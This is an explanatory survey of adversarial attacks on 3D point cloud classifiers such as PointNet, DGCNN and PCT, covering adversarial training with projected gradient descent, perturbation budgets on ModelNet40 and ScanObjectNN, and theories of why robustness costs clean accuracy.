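# Adversarial training for 3D point cloud recognition and its cost in clean accuracy

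## Point clouds, attacks on them and how adversarial training works

A point cloud is a set of points in space, each with three coordinates, that trace the surface of an object or a scene. Depth cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, produce point clouds directly. Software can also make them by sampling points from a computer-designed shape. Neural networks that identify the object in a point cloud have uses in robotics and self-driving cars. In *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, Xiang, Qi and Li (2018) showed that an attacker can make such a network misclassify a chair by shifting points by distances too small to notice or by adding new points. Their attacks could succeed every time while keeping the distortion within a limit they considered acceptable.

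Adversarial training is a defence against such attacks. The designer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to give the right answer on the attacked clouds. In *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020) broke two other defences with attacks designed against them, then turned to adversarial training as the most effective defence available. Adversarially trained networks often lose some accuracy on unmodified clouds.

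### Why the order of the points must not matter

A computer stores a cloud of 1,024 points as a table with 1,024 rows and three columns. The order of the rows carries no information, because shuffling them does not change the shape. A classifier should therefore give the same answer for all n! possible orders of a cloud of n points.

*PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the first widely used network for raw point clouds, compared several ways of handling point order on a standard set of 40 object classes. A plain network that took in the unsorted table all at once classified 24.2% of the test objects correctly. Sorting the rows first raised this to only 45.0%. A tiny displacement can reshuffle the sorted rows, because no ranking of points in several dimensions keeps all nearby points close together in the list. An LSTM, a network that reads the points one after another,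 reached 78.5%. Operations whose result cannot depend on order did best, with 83.8% for the average over all points and 87.1% for the maximum.

That finding became the common pipeline. Sun, Koenig and colleagues describe it as three stages. The first turns every point into a list of features. The second, pooling, merges the features of all points into one description of the object, by a rule that ignores order. The third consists of ordinary classification layers. In the PointNet that they trained, the same small network processes each point separately and expands its three coordinates to 64, 64, 128 and finally 1,024 numbers. Pooling then goes down each of the 1,024 columns and keeps the largest value, whichever point supplied it. One row of 1,024 numbers remains, and the last layers reduce it to 512, then 256, then 40 scores, one for each class. As a formula, with h for the network that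 each point passes through and γ for the final layers:

f(X) = γ( max over x in X of h(x) )

Other order-independent functions can replace the maximum. Using a sum gives essentially DeepSets, a related network, according to the survey *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025). The usual reason for preferring the maximum, given in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), is that it is selective, so the network can focus on the most informative features.

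Qi, Su and colleagues proved that a subset of the points, called the critical points, completely determines PointNet's output. If these points stay in place, others can be removed, and new ones can be added within certain limits, without changing the output. The subset has at most K members, where K is the number of pooled features. For a cloud of 1,024 points and K = 1,024, this bound allows every point to be critical, but in the team's pictures the critical points form only a sparse skeleton of the object. This explains why accidental damage does so little harm. With half the points missing, accuracy fell by 2.4 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the team chose the points to delete. But an attacker can choose which points to change. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (Kim and colleagues, 2020) shows a cloud of 1,024 points that PointNet misclassifies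 after 15 of them are moved.

### How far one point's influence reaches

The best-known networks share the pipeline and differ mainly in how much the first stage makes each point's features depend on the positions of other points. This determines which other points' features also change when an attacker moves one point.

Basic PointNet computes each point's features separately, so moving one point doesn't change the features of the others. The moved point can affect the result only if it supplies the maximum in some column before or after the move. The complete PointNet also has two auxiliary networks, called T-Nets, each of which computes a matrix from the whole cloud and uses it to realign every point or every feature. Moving one point can therefore affect all the others. Studies of adversarial training often leave the T-Nets out.

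*PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) groups points into neighbourhoods because PointNet cannot capture local shape. The network first scales the cloud to fit a ball of radius 1. It picks 512 well-spread centres, gathers the points within 0.2 of each centre and runs a small PointNet on every group. It then repeats this on the results, with 128 centres and a radius of 0.4, and finally pools everything. A moved point therefore changes the small groups that contain it. At the second level its effect can reach centres up to 0.6 away, and it spreads further only through the final pooling.

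DGCNN (dynamic graph convolutional neural network) uses nearest neighbours instead of fixed radii. In the classification version from *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018), the network finds each point's 20 nearest neighbours. For each neighbour it computes a feature from the point's own position and the offset between the two, then takes the maximum over the 20. The network has four such layers. After each layer it finds the neighbours again, now by distance between features rather than between positions in space, so two legs of a table or two shelves of a bookcase can become neighbours even though they are far apart. Wang and colleagues note that the region that can influence a point is as wide as the whole cloud, though sparsely filled. PointNet is the special case in which each point has only one neighbour, itself.

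The Point Cloud Transformer (PCT; Guo, Mu and colleagues, 2020) does not restrict each point to information from its neighbours. It uses attention, the mechanism behind large language models. In an attention layer, each point receives a weighted sum of the features of all points, and the weights depend on how well the features match. The weights do not fade strongly with distance, so a point on one wingtip can affect a point on the other within a single layer. PCT first summarises local neighbourhoods, which reduces the cloud to 256 sampled points. It then applies four attention layers, pools the results by maximum and by average, and joins the two outputs.

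Sun, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Robust 3D Point Cloud Recognition Using Self-Supervisions*, argue that this difference matters for defence because a perturbation has less opportunity to spread on its way to the output when a network relies on local features. They say this explains why DGCNN was the most robust of the three designs they tested. The argument is plausible when comparing DGCNN with PCT, but it fits PointNet less well, since a perturbation in PointNet does not spread between points before pooling.

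### The two main datasets

Most of the experiments use ModelNet40, a subset of the large ModelNet collection of computer-designed shapes that Wu, Song and colleagues (2014) assembled in *3D ShapeNets*. It contains 12,311 shapes in 40 classes, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. Researchers usually sample 1,024 points evenly from each surface, then rescale the cloud so that its coordinates lie between −1 and 1. The size of the test set limits what small differences in accuracy can show. Each test object accounts for 0.04 percentage points, so a gap of 0.3 percentage points between two networks is a difference of about seven objects.

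The shapes in ModelNet40 are clean and complete, unlike real scans. Uy, Pham and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification*, built ScanObjectNN to show how much that matters. Its objects come from scans of real rooms, and they include some of the background or lack parts that were hidden from the scanner. The dataset holds 2,902 objects in 15 classes and has several variants. According to *Let Images Give You More* (2022), the hardest variant contains randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled copies of the objects, for a total of 11,416 training clouds and 2,882 test clouds, or about five per object.

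The table gives the accuracy of the four networks without any attack. Guo and colleagues collected the ModelNet40 figures, which are for 1,024 points without surface normals. The ScanObjectNN figures appear in *Adaptive Channel Encoding for Point Cloud Analysis* (2021), which has no entry for PCT.

| Network | What one moved point can change before the final pooling | ModelNet40 (%) | ScanObjectNN, hardest variant (%) |
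|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | its own features only (without T-Nets) | 89.2 | 68.2 |
| PointNet++ | groups around centres up to 0.6 away | 90.7 | 77.9 |
| DGCNN | points that have it among their 20 nearest, then those points' neighbours | 92.9 | 78.1 |
| PCT | all points, within one layer | 93.2 | – |

### Kinds of attack and their budgets

An attacker can shift a cloud's existing points, add new ones, or drop some, preferably those on which the classification depends most. Sun, Cao and colleagues set up all three attacks in a comparable form. Their shifting attack can move every point slightly. Their adding attack copies 100 points, displaces the copies slightly and then optimises only the copies' positions. Their dropping attack scores all points by their importance to the correct answer, deletes the top few, and repeats this on the remaining points until it has deleted about 100. They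 made shifting their main test because they found it the strongest of the three, and because added and missing points are easier to detect.

Moving a chair's points far enough can turn it into a table, so an attack without limits does not test a model's robustness. Every test therefore sets a perturbation budget, which limits how much an attack may change the points. The most common kind, an L∞ limit, allows each x, y or z value to change by at most ε. With ε = 0.05, each point can move anywhere inside a cube centred on its original position, and a point moved to a corner of the cube travels 0.05 × √3, or about 0.087.

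A Euclidean budget, or L2 limit, instead restricts the total displacement, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all coordinates. A cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates, so changing each by exactly 0.05 gives a total of 0.05 × √3,072, or about 2.77. An attacker with a Euclidean budget of 2.77 could make that same change everywhere, or could move a single point by 2.77, far enough to carry it past the opposite side of the object. Sun, Koenig and colleagues observed that, in practice, Euclidean attacks tend to concentrate on a few key points, while per-coordinate attacks disturb the whole cloud. Robust accuracies under the two kinds of budget are therefore not comparable, even when their ε values are similar.

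Neither formula works if the attack changes the number of points, because the points in the two clouds no longer match one to one. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi and Bajić, 2023) describes the usual substitutes, the Hausdorff and Chamfer distances. Both use the distance from each point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these values, and the Chamfer distance is their sum. Some attacks instead limit how many points change, but not how far they move.

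The value ε = 0.05 is common in the literature, but its basis is fairly thin. Sun, Koenig and colleagues chose it by inspection and remarked that nobody had measured how much distortion of a point cloud people can tolerate. Sun, Cao and colleagues kept it because, they argued, clouds with this much distortion are at the edge of what people still recognise. They also noted that 0.05 is 2.5% of the range from −1 to 1, close to the usual budget for images of 8 out of 255 brightness levels, or about 3%. Undefended networks fail well below ε = 0.05. The PointNet that Sun, Koenig and colleagues attacked had an accuracy of 88.3% on clean clouds, 7.1% at ε = 0.01 and 1.3% at ε = 0.05. The original PointNet recipe adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every coordinate during training, but this does little to prepare a network for much smaller displacements chosen to cause errors.

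Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. Attacks differ, too, in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's structure and parameters and can compute how each coordinate affects the output. A black-box attacker can only submit clouds and look at the answers, or compute an attack on another network and hope that it also works on the target. Most research is on white-box attacks, and 25 of the 27 attacks that Naderi and Bajić tabulate require full access.

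### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which researchers took over from work on images. It needs a loss function L, a number that is small when the network is confident of the right answer and large when it is confident of a wrong one. Training normally lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights. PGD holds the weights fixed and raises the loss by adjusting the points:

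xₛ₊₁ = Π( xₛ + α · sign( ∇L(xₛ, y; θ) ) )

Here xₛ is the cloud after s steps, y the correct label and θ the network's weights. The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss changes as each coordinate increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of the gradient, so every coordinate with a non-zero gradient moves by the same step size α. The projection Π clips any coordinate that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit.

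If a point starts at (0.30, −0.20, 0.70), with ε = 0.05 and α = 0.01, and the gradient has the signs (+, −, +) at every step, the first step moves the point to (0.31, −0.21, 0.71). After five steps it is at (0.35, −0.25, 0.75), and each coordinate has changed by the full ε. The sixth step would take it to (0.36, −0.26, 0.76), but the projection returns it to (0.35, −0.25, 0.75), and the same happens at the seventh step. Without the projection, the point would be at (0.37, −0.27, 0.77) after seven steps.

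On a real network, the gradient signs can change between steps because the other points move too and the loss depends on all of them together. In a basic PointNet, many gradients are also exactly zero. A point that doesn't supply the maximum in any column has no effect on the output, so PGD doesn't move it in that step. Max pooling hinders adversarial training partly because gradients reach only the points that supply a maximum.

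Attacks usually start from a random position inside the budget rather than from the original cloud, which affects how many steps they need. With ε = 0.05, a coordinate may have to move 0.10 to get from one limit to the other, but seven steps of 0.01 cover only 0.07. If the signs stay constant, 70% of the coordinates reach the limit. For short attacks, Sun, Koenig and colleagues use a smaller step, ε divided by the number of steps, so seven steps cover 0.05 and half the coordinates reach the limit. Short attacks like these are used for training. For testing, both this team and Sun, Cao and colleagues run 200 steps. The latter use steps of 0.005, so a coordinate could travel twenty times its budget, which leaves ample room to correct earlier steps.

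### Training on attacked clouds

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss over the training objects. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done the worst that the budget allows:

min over θ of E[ max over σ in S of L(x + σ, y; θ) ]

E is the average over all training objects x with their labels y, σ is the perturbation, and S is the set of perturbations within the budget. The attacker maximizes the loss in the inner problem, and the designer minimizes the average of that maximum in the outer one. No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of realistic size, so PGD approximates it. If the attack is weak, the network trains on clouds that are easier than the worst case, and its low training loss is weak evidence of robustness to stronger attacks.

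With the settings that Sun, Cao and colleagues used for PointNet and DGCNN, each training batch contains 32 labeled clouds of 1,024 points, or 98,304 coordinates in all. The program first adds a random offset between −0.05 and 0.05 to each coordinate. It then runs the inner attack, which takes seven steps with the network's weights held fixed. In each step, the program runs the clouds through the network, computes the loss and its gradient with respect to the coordinates, moves every coordinate by 0.01 in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result.

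The program runs the 32 adversarial clouds through the network again and computes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. If the attack lowers that probability from 0.90 to 0.20 for a certain chair, the loss for that chair rises from 0.11 to 1.61. The program then calculates how each weight affects the average loss of the batch and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. The chair's label is still "chair", so the update pushes the network towards the right answer on the distorted cloud. The program then discards the adversarial clouds. By the time the same chair comes round again, the weights have changed, so the old attack is out of date and PGD has to compute a new one.

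The inner steps greatly increase the computation that training requires. An ordinary update takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Each inner step adds another such pair, and the steps cannot run in parallel because each starts from the position the last one reached. An update with PGD-7 therefore takes eight pairs of passes. ModelNet40 yields 308 batches of 32, so 250 rounds through the data make 77,000 updates. These take 77,000 pairs of passes in ordinary training and 616,000 in adversarial training with PGD-7. Sun, Koenig and colleagues, who trained with 1, 7 and 20 steps, confirm that training time grows linearly with the number of steps, and they describe the choice as a trade-off between computation and robustness.

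Besides the number of steps, the designer must choose the type of attack, how to generate it, and the budget ε. Most studies train only on shifted points, which does not ensure robustness against an attacker who deletes points. Hybrid training addresses this gap by mixing several kinds of attack. Some methods replace the gradient loop with a second network that learns to generate the noise. With ε = 0, the procedure is the same as ordinary training. As ε grows, the network has to give the same answer over a larger region around each cloud, until the regions of similar objects begin to overlap.

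The last decision concerns the share of clean examples. In the formula above the network never trains on an untouched cloud. A designer who worries about clean accuracy can put some back by minimising a weighted sum:

w · L(x, y; θ) + (1 − w) · L(x + σ, y; θ)

Setting w = 0 gives plain adversarial training, and w = 1 gives ordinary training. Values in between require a little extra computation for the clean clouds, far less than the inner attack takes.

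### Measuring the gain and the cost

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test objects that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a specified attack. This figure is only an upper bound on the network's true robustness, because a stronger attack, with more steps or with knowledge of the defence, may lower it. Some papers instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that reach their goal. For targeted attacks, this rate can't be converted into robust accuracy, because an attack meant to make the network classify a chair as an aeroplane fails if the output is "stool", even though that output is also wrong. For untargeted attacks, the conversion depends on which errors are counted. If a network has 88% clean accuracy and 44% robust accuracy, the attack success rate is 50% when measured only on objects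 that the network classified correctly before the attack, but 56% when every error under attack is counted.

The cost in clean accuracy is the clean accuracy of the normally trained network minus that of the defended one. For example, Sun, Cao and colleagues tested PointNet on ModelNet40, using 200 steps of PGD at ε = 0.05 to measure robust accuracy. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 88.7% to 87.7%, a cost of 1.0 percentage point, or about 25 of the 2,468 test objects. It raised robust accuracy from 0.3% to 37.9%, a gain of 37.6 points, or about 930 objects.

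The measured drop in clean accuracy depends on the choice of baseline. The team had removed the T-Nets and adjusted the learning rate before this comparison. Without those changes, their normally trained PointNet reached only 88.0%. The same defended network would show a drop of 0.3 points from that figure, and 1.5 points from the 89.2% that Qi, Su and colleagues published for the complete PointNet.

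## Theories of why robustness can cost clean accuracy

In the experiment by Sun, Cao and colleagues, adversarial training lowered PointNet's clean accuracy by 1.0 percentage point. Under the same attack budget, DGCNN lost 0.9 points, from 91.5% to 90.6%, and PCT lost 2.4, from 92.1% to 89.7%. Image classifiers often lose more, and most theories of why accuracy drops come from work on images. Those theories differ on whether any training method could avoid the drop. If robustness and clean accuracy conflict because of the data itself, even unlimited training examples will not prevent it. If the drop comes from small datasets or from the way networks learn, better methods might prevent it. Doubtful labels may also contribute.

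### One reliable feature and many weak ones

The best-known argument that the cost can be unavoidable comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They invented a classification task with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Every object has d + 1 features:

- x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- x₂ to x_{d+1} each follow a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

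Suppose p = 0.95. The first feature then gives the right class 95% of the time, and an attacker must change it by at least 1 to reverse its sign. Take d = 3,072, the number of coordinates in a cloud of 1,024 points, and η = 3/√3,072, or about 0.054. Each of the other features is then weak, with a sign that matches the label only 52% of the time. But the average of all 3,072 weak features has a mean of 0.054 times y and a standard deviation of 0.018, a third as large, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore relies mostly on the weak features.

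An attacker can exploit this by shifting each weak feature by 2η against the label. The shift is about 0.108, a ninth of the feature's standard deviation, but it changes the feature's mean from ηy to −ηy, so the average gives the wrong class 99.9% of the time.

Combining x₁ with the weak features does not solve the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy against this attacker of at most

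δp / (1 − p)

The proof relies on attacked objects looking like clean objects of the other class. Let A be the classifier's error rate on clean objects whose x₁ agrees with the label, and B its error rate on clean objects whose x₁ is misleading. The total clean error is pA + (1 − p)B, which can be at most δ. If an attack shifts the weak features of an object of class +1 with x₁ = +1, the object looks exactly like a clean object of class −1 with a misleading x₁. The classifier treats the two alike, so its accuracy on such attacked objects equals its error rate on the clean ones, B. By the same reasoning, its accuracy on attacked objects with a misleading x₁ is A. The robust accuracy is therefore pB + (1 − p)A. Since p is at least one half, this is largest when A = 0 and B = δ/(1 − p), which gives the bound pδ/(1 − p).

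With 99% clean accuracy, δ is 0.01. A classifier that makes all its errors on the 5% of objects with a misleading x₁ gets 20% of those wrong, so its robust accuracy is 0.95 × 20%, or 19%. At 96% clean accuracy, the bound on robust accuracy rises to 76%. At 95%, it reaches 95%, which a classifier using only x₁ achieves. Full robustness in this task lowers clean accuracy by almost five points, and more training data would not prevent the loss, because the bound holds for every classifier.

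These results are proved only for the invented task. The values 0.054 and 0.108 are not comparable to the usual point-cloud budget of 0.05, because the invented features are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, whereas the coordinates of a cloud lie between −1 and 1 and depend heavily on one another. The general pattern might carry over to point clouds, with a network giving up weak signals to gain robustness and giving up more of them as the budget grows.

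Tsipras and colleagues found that clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, fell as the budget grew. It was 92.2% without adversarial training, and 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% with budgets of 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels out of 255. Filling half of each training batch with clean images raised clean accuracy at the largest budget to 84.7%, but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%.

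In the invented task, adversarial training produces a classifier with equal clean and robust accuracy. In the point-cloud experiment by Sun, Cao and colleagues, however, robust accuracy stayed far below clean accuracy, at 37.9% for PointNet and 62.0% for DGCNN. A conflict between reliable and weak features could explain the small loss in clean accuracy, but something else must be keeping robust accuracy so low.

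### Fragile features in real data

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) studied whether real data contain such weak signals, using images. It defines a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an input x. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is useful but non-robust, or fragile, if that average turns negative once an attacker has perturbed every input within the budget.

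Their main experiment trained a network on fragile features alone. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, picked a class at random, perturbed the image slightly until a normally trained network assigned it to that class, and gave it that label. A picture of a cat could be labelled "ship", so the labels look random to a person. A new network trained on this dataset classified 63.3% of the unmodified test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data and 10% for guessing. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the assigned classes. In a harsher version, all images of a class received the same wrong label, which made their visible content consistently misleading, and accuracy was still 43.7%.

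This is good evidence that ordinary image classifiers use fragile features, but weaker evidence that robustness must reduce accuracy. Giving up fragile features lowers clean accuracy only if the remaining features aren't enough to classify the data equally well. Ilyas and colleagues describe a closely related setting in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Ordinary training produces a fragile classifier instead, while adversarial training finds the robust one.

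Later papers have narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit weaknesses in one set of weights and do not correspond to any feature of the data. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features are useful in general, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

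*Beyond Defenses* (2026) argues that the account also applies to point clouds, where networks exploit cues such as sampling density and viewpoint that do not alter the underlying shape. Viewpoint is a more plausible cue in ScanObjectNN's partial scans than in ModelNet40's complete shapes. Fine surface detail is a good candidate for such a cue in both datasets. If 1,024 points evenly cover a sphere of radius 1, each occupies a patch about 0.11 wide. An attacker who can move every coordinate by 0.05 can therefore change the point spacing and local curvature substantially while preserving the overall shape.

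An experiment from psychology suggests that accuracy may depend little on fine detail. Fu, Kellman and Lu (2025), in *Hierarchical Abstraction Enables Human-Like 3D Object Recognition in Deep Learning Models*, rebuilt 70 ModelNet40 objects out of small cubes and sampled new points from the cubes' faces. This destroys local curvature but keeps the overall shape. With cubes of side 0.1, a normally trained DGCNN still identified 95.7% of the objects when choosing among ten classes. If fine detail adds so little to accuracy, a network that learns to ignore it should lose little, which would fit the small drops in clean accuracy on ModelNet40. However, the ten classes were easy to tell apart, and detail may matter more when the network has to choose among all forty.

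### Too few examples or too small a network

Other theories concern how many examples are needed to find an accurate and robust classifier, which may exist. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) analysed two classes scattered around opposite centres in d dimensions. They chose the distance between the centres and the amount of scatter so that one training example is enough for ordinary classification. With high probability, a rule that compares each new object with that example misclassifies at most 1% of objects.

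Robustness requires more examples. For a perturbation budget ε that is at most one quarter and not vanishingly small, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough to keep the error at 1%. A proven lower limit applies to every learning method and every type of network. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, the expected robust error is close to one half, no better than guessing. For d = 3,072, √d is about 55. The formulas contain unspecified constants, so they don't show how many objects a training set needs.

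The theorem has an exception when every feature is either +1 or −1. A classifier can then round its inputs first, which undoes any small perturbation, and one example is enough again. Schmidt and colleagues think this is why robustness is comparatively easy to achieve on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white. Point coordinates are continuous, so point-cloud classifiers probably can't use rounding in this way.

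Strictly speaking, this theory explains low robust accuracy, but not a fall in clean accuracy. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed that adding correctly labelled examples to the training data can lower clean accuracy, even when a perfect predictor exists and the labels contain no noise.

In their three-dimensional example, with simple numbers filled in, the true rule is y = x₁, so the correct weights are (1, 0, 0). The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with y = 0. The learner chooses the smallest weights that fit, which are (0, 0, 0). If a second, correctly labeled example is added, (1, 1, 0) with y = 1, the smallest weights that fit both are (½, ½, 0). The weight on x₁ has improved, but the weight on x₂, which was correct, is now wrong. If x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and their squares average 1 and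 10 in the population, the expected squared error rises from 1 to ¼ × (1 + 10), or 2.75. A third example in which only x₂ is nonzero would restore the correct weights.

Adversarial training adds perturbed copies in the same way, and each copy constrains the network in some directions but still allows errors in others. The proof by Raghunathan and colleagues covers only linear regression. For neural networks, they ran an experiment on CIFAR-10 and found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the training set grew. They infer that the gap might vanish with unlimited data.

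Tsipras and colleagues had observed nearly the opposite. With few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, because it acted like extra data. As they added images, the benefit shrank and eventually became a loss. Given these differing results on images, it is unclear whether collecting more shapes would reduce the loss in clean accuracy for point clouds. Training on larger and larger portions of ModelNet40 would test this directly.

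A shortage of training examples can't be the whole explanation for the loss of clean accuracy. ModelNet40 has 9,843 training shapes, or about 246 per class, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. If the shortage alone determined the loss, it would be larger on ModelNet40. Yet the loss is 0.9 to 2.4 points on ModelNet40 and 12.6 points on CIFAR-10 in the experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, at a perturbation budget that covers a similar share of the input range. The tasks differ in too many ways for a clean comparison.

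Another possibility is that the network is too small. A decision boundary that stays a certain distance from every training cloud is more complex than one that only separates the clouds, and a network may be able to represent only the simpler one. Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that this explains the loss of clean accuracy on images, since deep networks can memorise even randomly labelled data.

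Robust accuracy on the training set helps to tell the two explanations apart. A network that is too small will have low robust accuracy even on the training set, while a network with too few examples will do well there and badly on the test set. Schmidt and colleagues found the second pattern on CIFAR-10, where their network fitted the training images fully even under attack but reached only 47% robust accuracy on test images. On ModelNet40, PointNet and DGCNN differ by 24 points in robust accuracy, yet adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by nearly the same amount in both. PointNet's simpler design may limit its robustness, but it doesn't seem to increase the loss in clean accuracy.

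### When the classes lie far apart

The most direct reply to Tsipras and colleagues is *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020). They proved that if any two objects of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to perturbations of size r.

The classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member. Suppose the classes are more than 0.10 apart and an attacker moves a chair by at most 0.05. Every table is more than 0.10 from the original chair, so it is more than 0.05 from the altered one. The altered chair is still within 0.05 of the original, so the classifier still labels it a chair.

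This does not contradict the bound of Tsipras and colleagues, because the classes in their invented data overlap: normal distributions have no outer edge, and x₁ sometimes indicates the wrong class. The dispute is about whether classes overlap in real data, so Yang and colleagues measured the distance between classes in four image datasets, defining distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1.

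| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

The theorem requires a ratio of at least 2, and all four datasets meet this requirement once a handful of duplicate or very noisy images are removed. Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of clean accuracy is not inherent in these tasks and must come from current training methods. They cite overfitting as evidence. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of the clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of the clean test images, a gap of 16 points, compared with 6 for ordinary training.

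If overfitting causes the loss in clean accuracy, standard remedies should help, and to some extent they do. The team tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of adversarial training from 91.7% to 93.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%. Ordinary training with dropout reached 96.7%, so most of the loss in clean accuracy remained. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by 1.7 points while robust accuracy fell by 0.4. Dropout helped TRADES more. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method, which is based on splitting robust error into ordinary errors and errors near the decision boundary.

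The weak point of the separation argument is that it proves a classifier exists without showing that a network can learn it. The classifier in the proof is defined using every possible member of every class, including those outside the training set. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an object can be far from all other classes and still be closer to one of their members than to any training example of its own class. A classifier that assigns the label of the nearest training example will then misclassify it.

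*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) formalizes this gap in a theorem called "No Free Robustness". It describes a family of tasks, each of which has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. A simple learning method reaches 100% clean accuracy on every task, but no learning method averages even 51% robust accuracy over the family. Clean accuracy is easy to achieve because one fragile coordinate always reveals the label. The label also follows from the robust features, but the training examples don't determine the rule. Yang and colleagues can therefore be right that a robust classifier exists, and Schmidt and colleagues right that nobody can find it with the available data.

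The papers from 2026 do not settle whether or why robustness must reduce clean accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026) treats the trade-off as an inherent flaw of adversarial training but also cites theoretical work that doubts its necessity. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still gives conflicting distributions and fragile features as the main explanations. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust image classifiers with normally trained ones of the same or similar architecture and found that the robust ones were still substantially less accurate on clean data, by an amount that depended on the dataset.

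For point clouds, nobody appears to have published the measurement that the separation argument depends on, and it would be harder to interpret than for images. Because the points have no fixed order, the distance between two clouds has to be the smallest one over all ways of pairing their points. Two independent random samples from the surface of the same vase could easily be more than 0.10 apart under this measure, because neighbouring points are already about that far apart. A dataset might therefore pass the test even if it contained identical shapes under different labels. Comparing the surfaces themselves would be more informative than comparing samples.

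The closest published evidence concerns the features that networks compute. *3D-ANC* (2025) plotted PointNet's features for clean point clouds and found that different classes overlapped substantially, even after adversarial training. This overlap shows that the trained networks separate the classes poorly, but it doesn't show whether the shapes themselves are separable.

### Shapes with doubtful labels

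Separation between classes is least likely to hold where people would hesitate over the label. In ModelNet40 the worst case is the flower pot. *PointHop* (2019), which introduced a classification method designed to be explainable, reports that the method recognised only two of the 20 flower pots in the test set. It misclassified eleven as plants and six as vases, and also misclassified six cups as vases. *ExpPoint-MAE* (2023) found that a transformer also mistook flower pots for plants and vases. It judged these errors plausible from a human point of view, since many of the plants stand in pots and many of the pots are shaped like vases.

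Saeid, Salarpour and MohajerAnsari (2025), in *Enhancing 3D Point Cloud Classification with ModelNet-R and Point-SkipNet*, went through five such classes by hand. They reclassified 72 of the 169 flower pots as vases, 171 of the 339 plants as flower pots, and 55 of the 99 cups as vases. Altogether they reclassified 330 of the 1,266 shapes in these classes and deleted 19. PointNet scored 91.4% on the cleaned dataset, compared with a published 89.2% on the original, and DGCNN scored 94.0%, compared with 92.9%. For both networks, the gain is larger than the loss in clean accuracy from adversarial training in the experiments of Sun, Cao and colleagues.

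Doubtful labels could increase the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. If a "vase" and a "flower pot" differ by less than 0.10 in every coordinate, the regions around them overlap at ε = 0.05, and no classifier can label every point cloud in both regions correctly. A classifier trained in the ordinary way can still tell the two shapes apart by some minor detail, or memorise them. The loss of clean accuracy should then fall mostly on the ambiguous classes. The 349 shapes that Saeid and colleagues moved or deleted make up 2.8% of ModelNet40, enough in principle to account for a one-point loss. One could test whether they do by comparing accuracy class by class before and after adversarial training, or by repeating the training on the cleaned labels.

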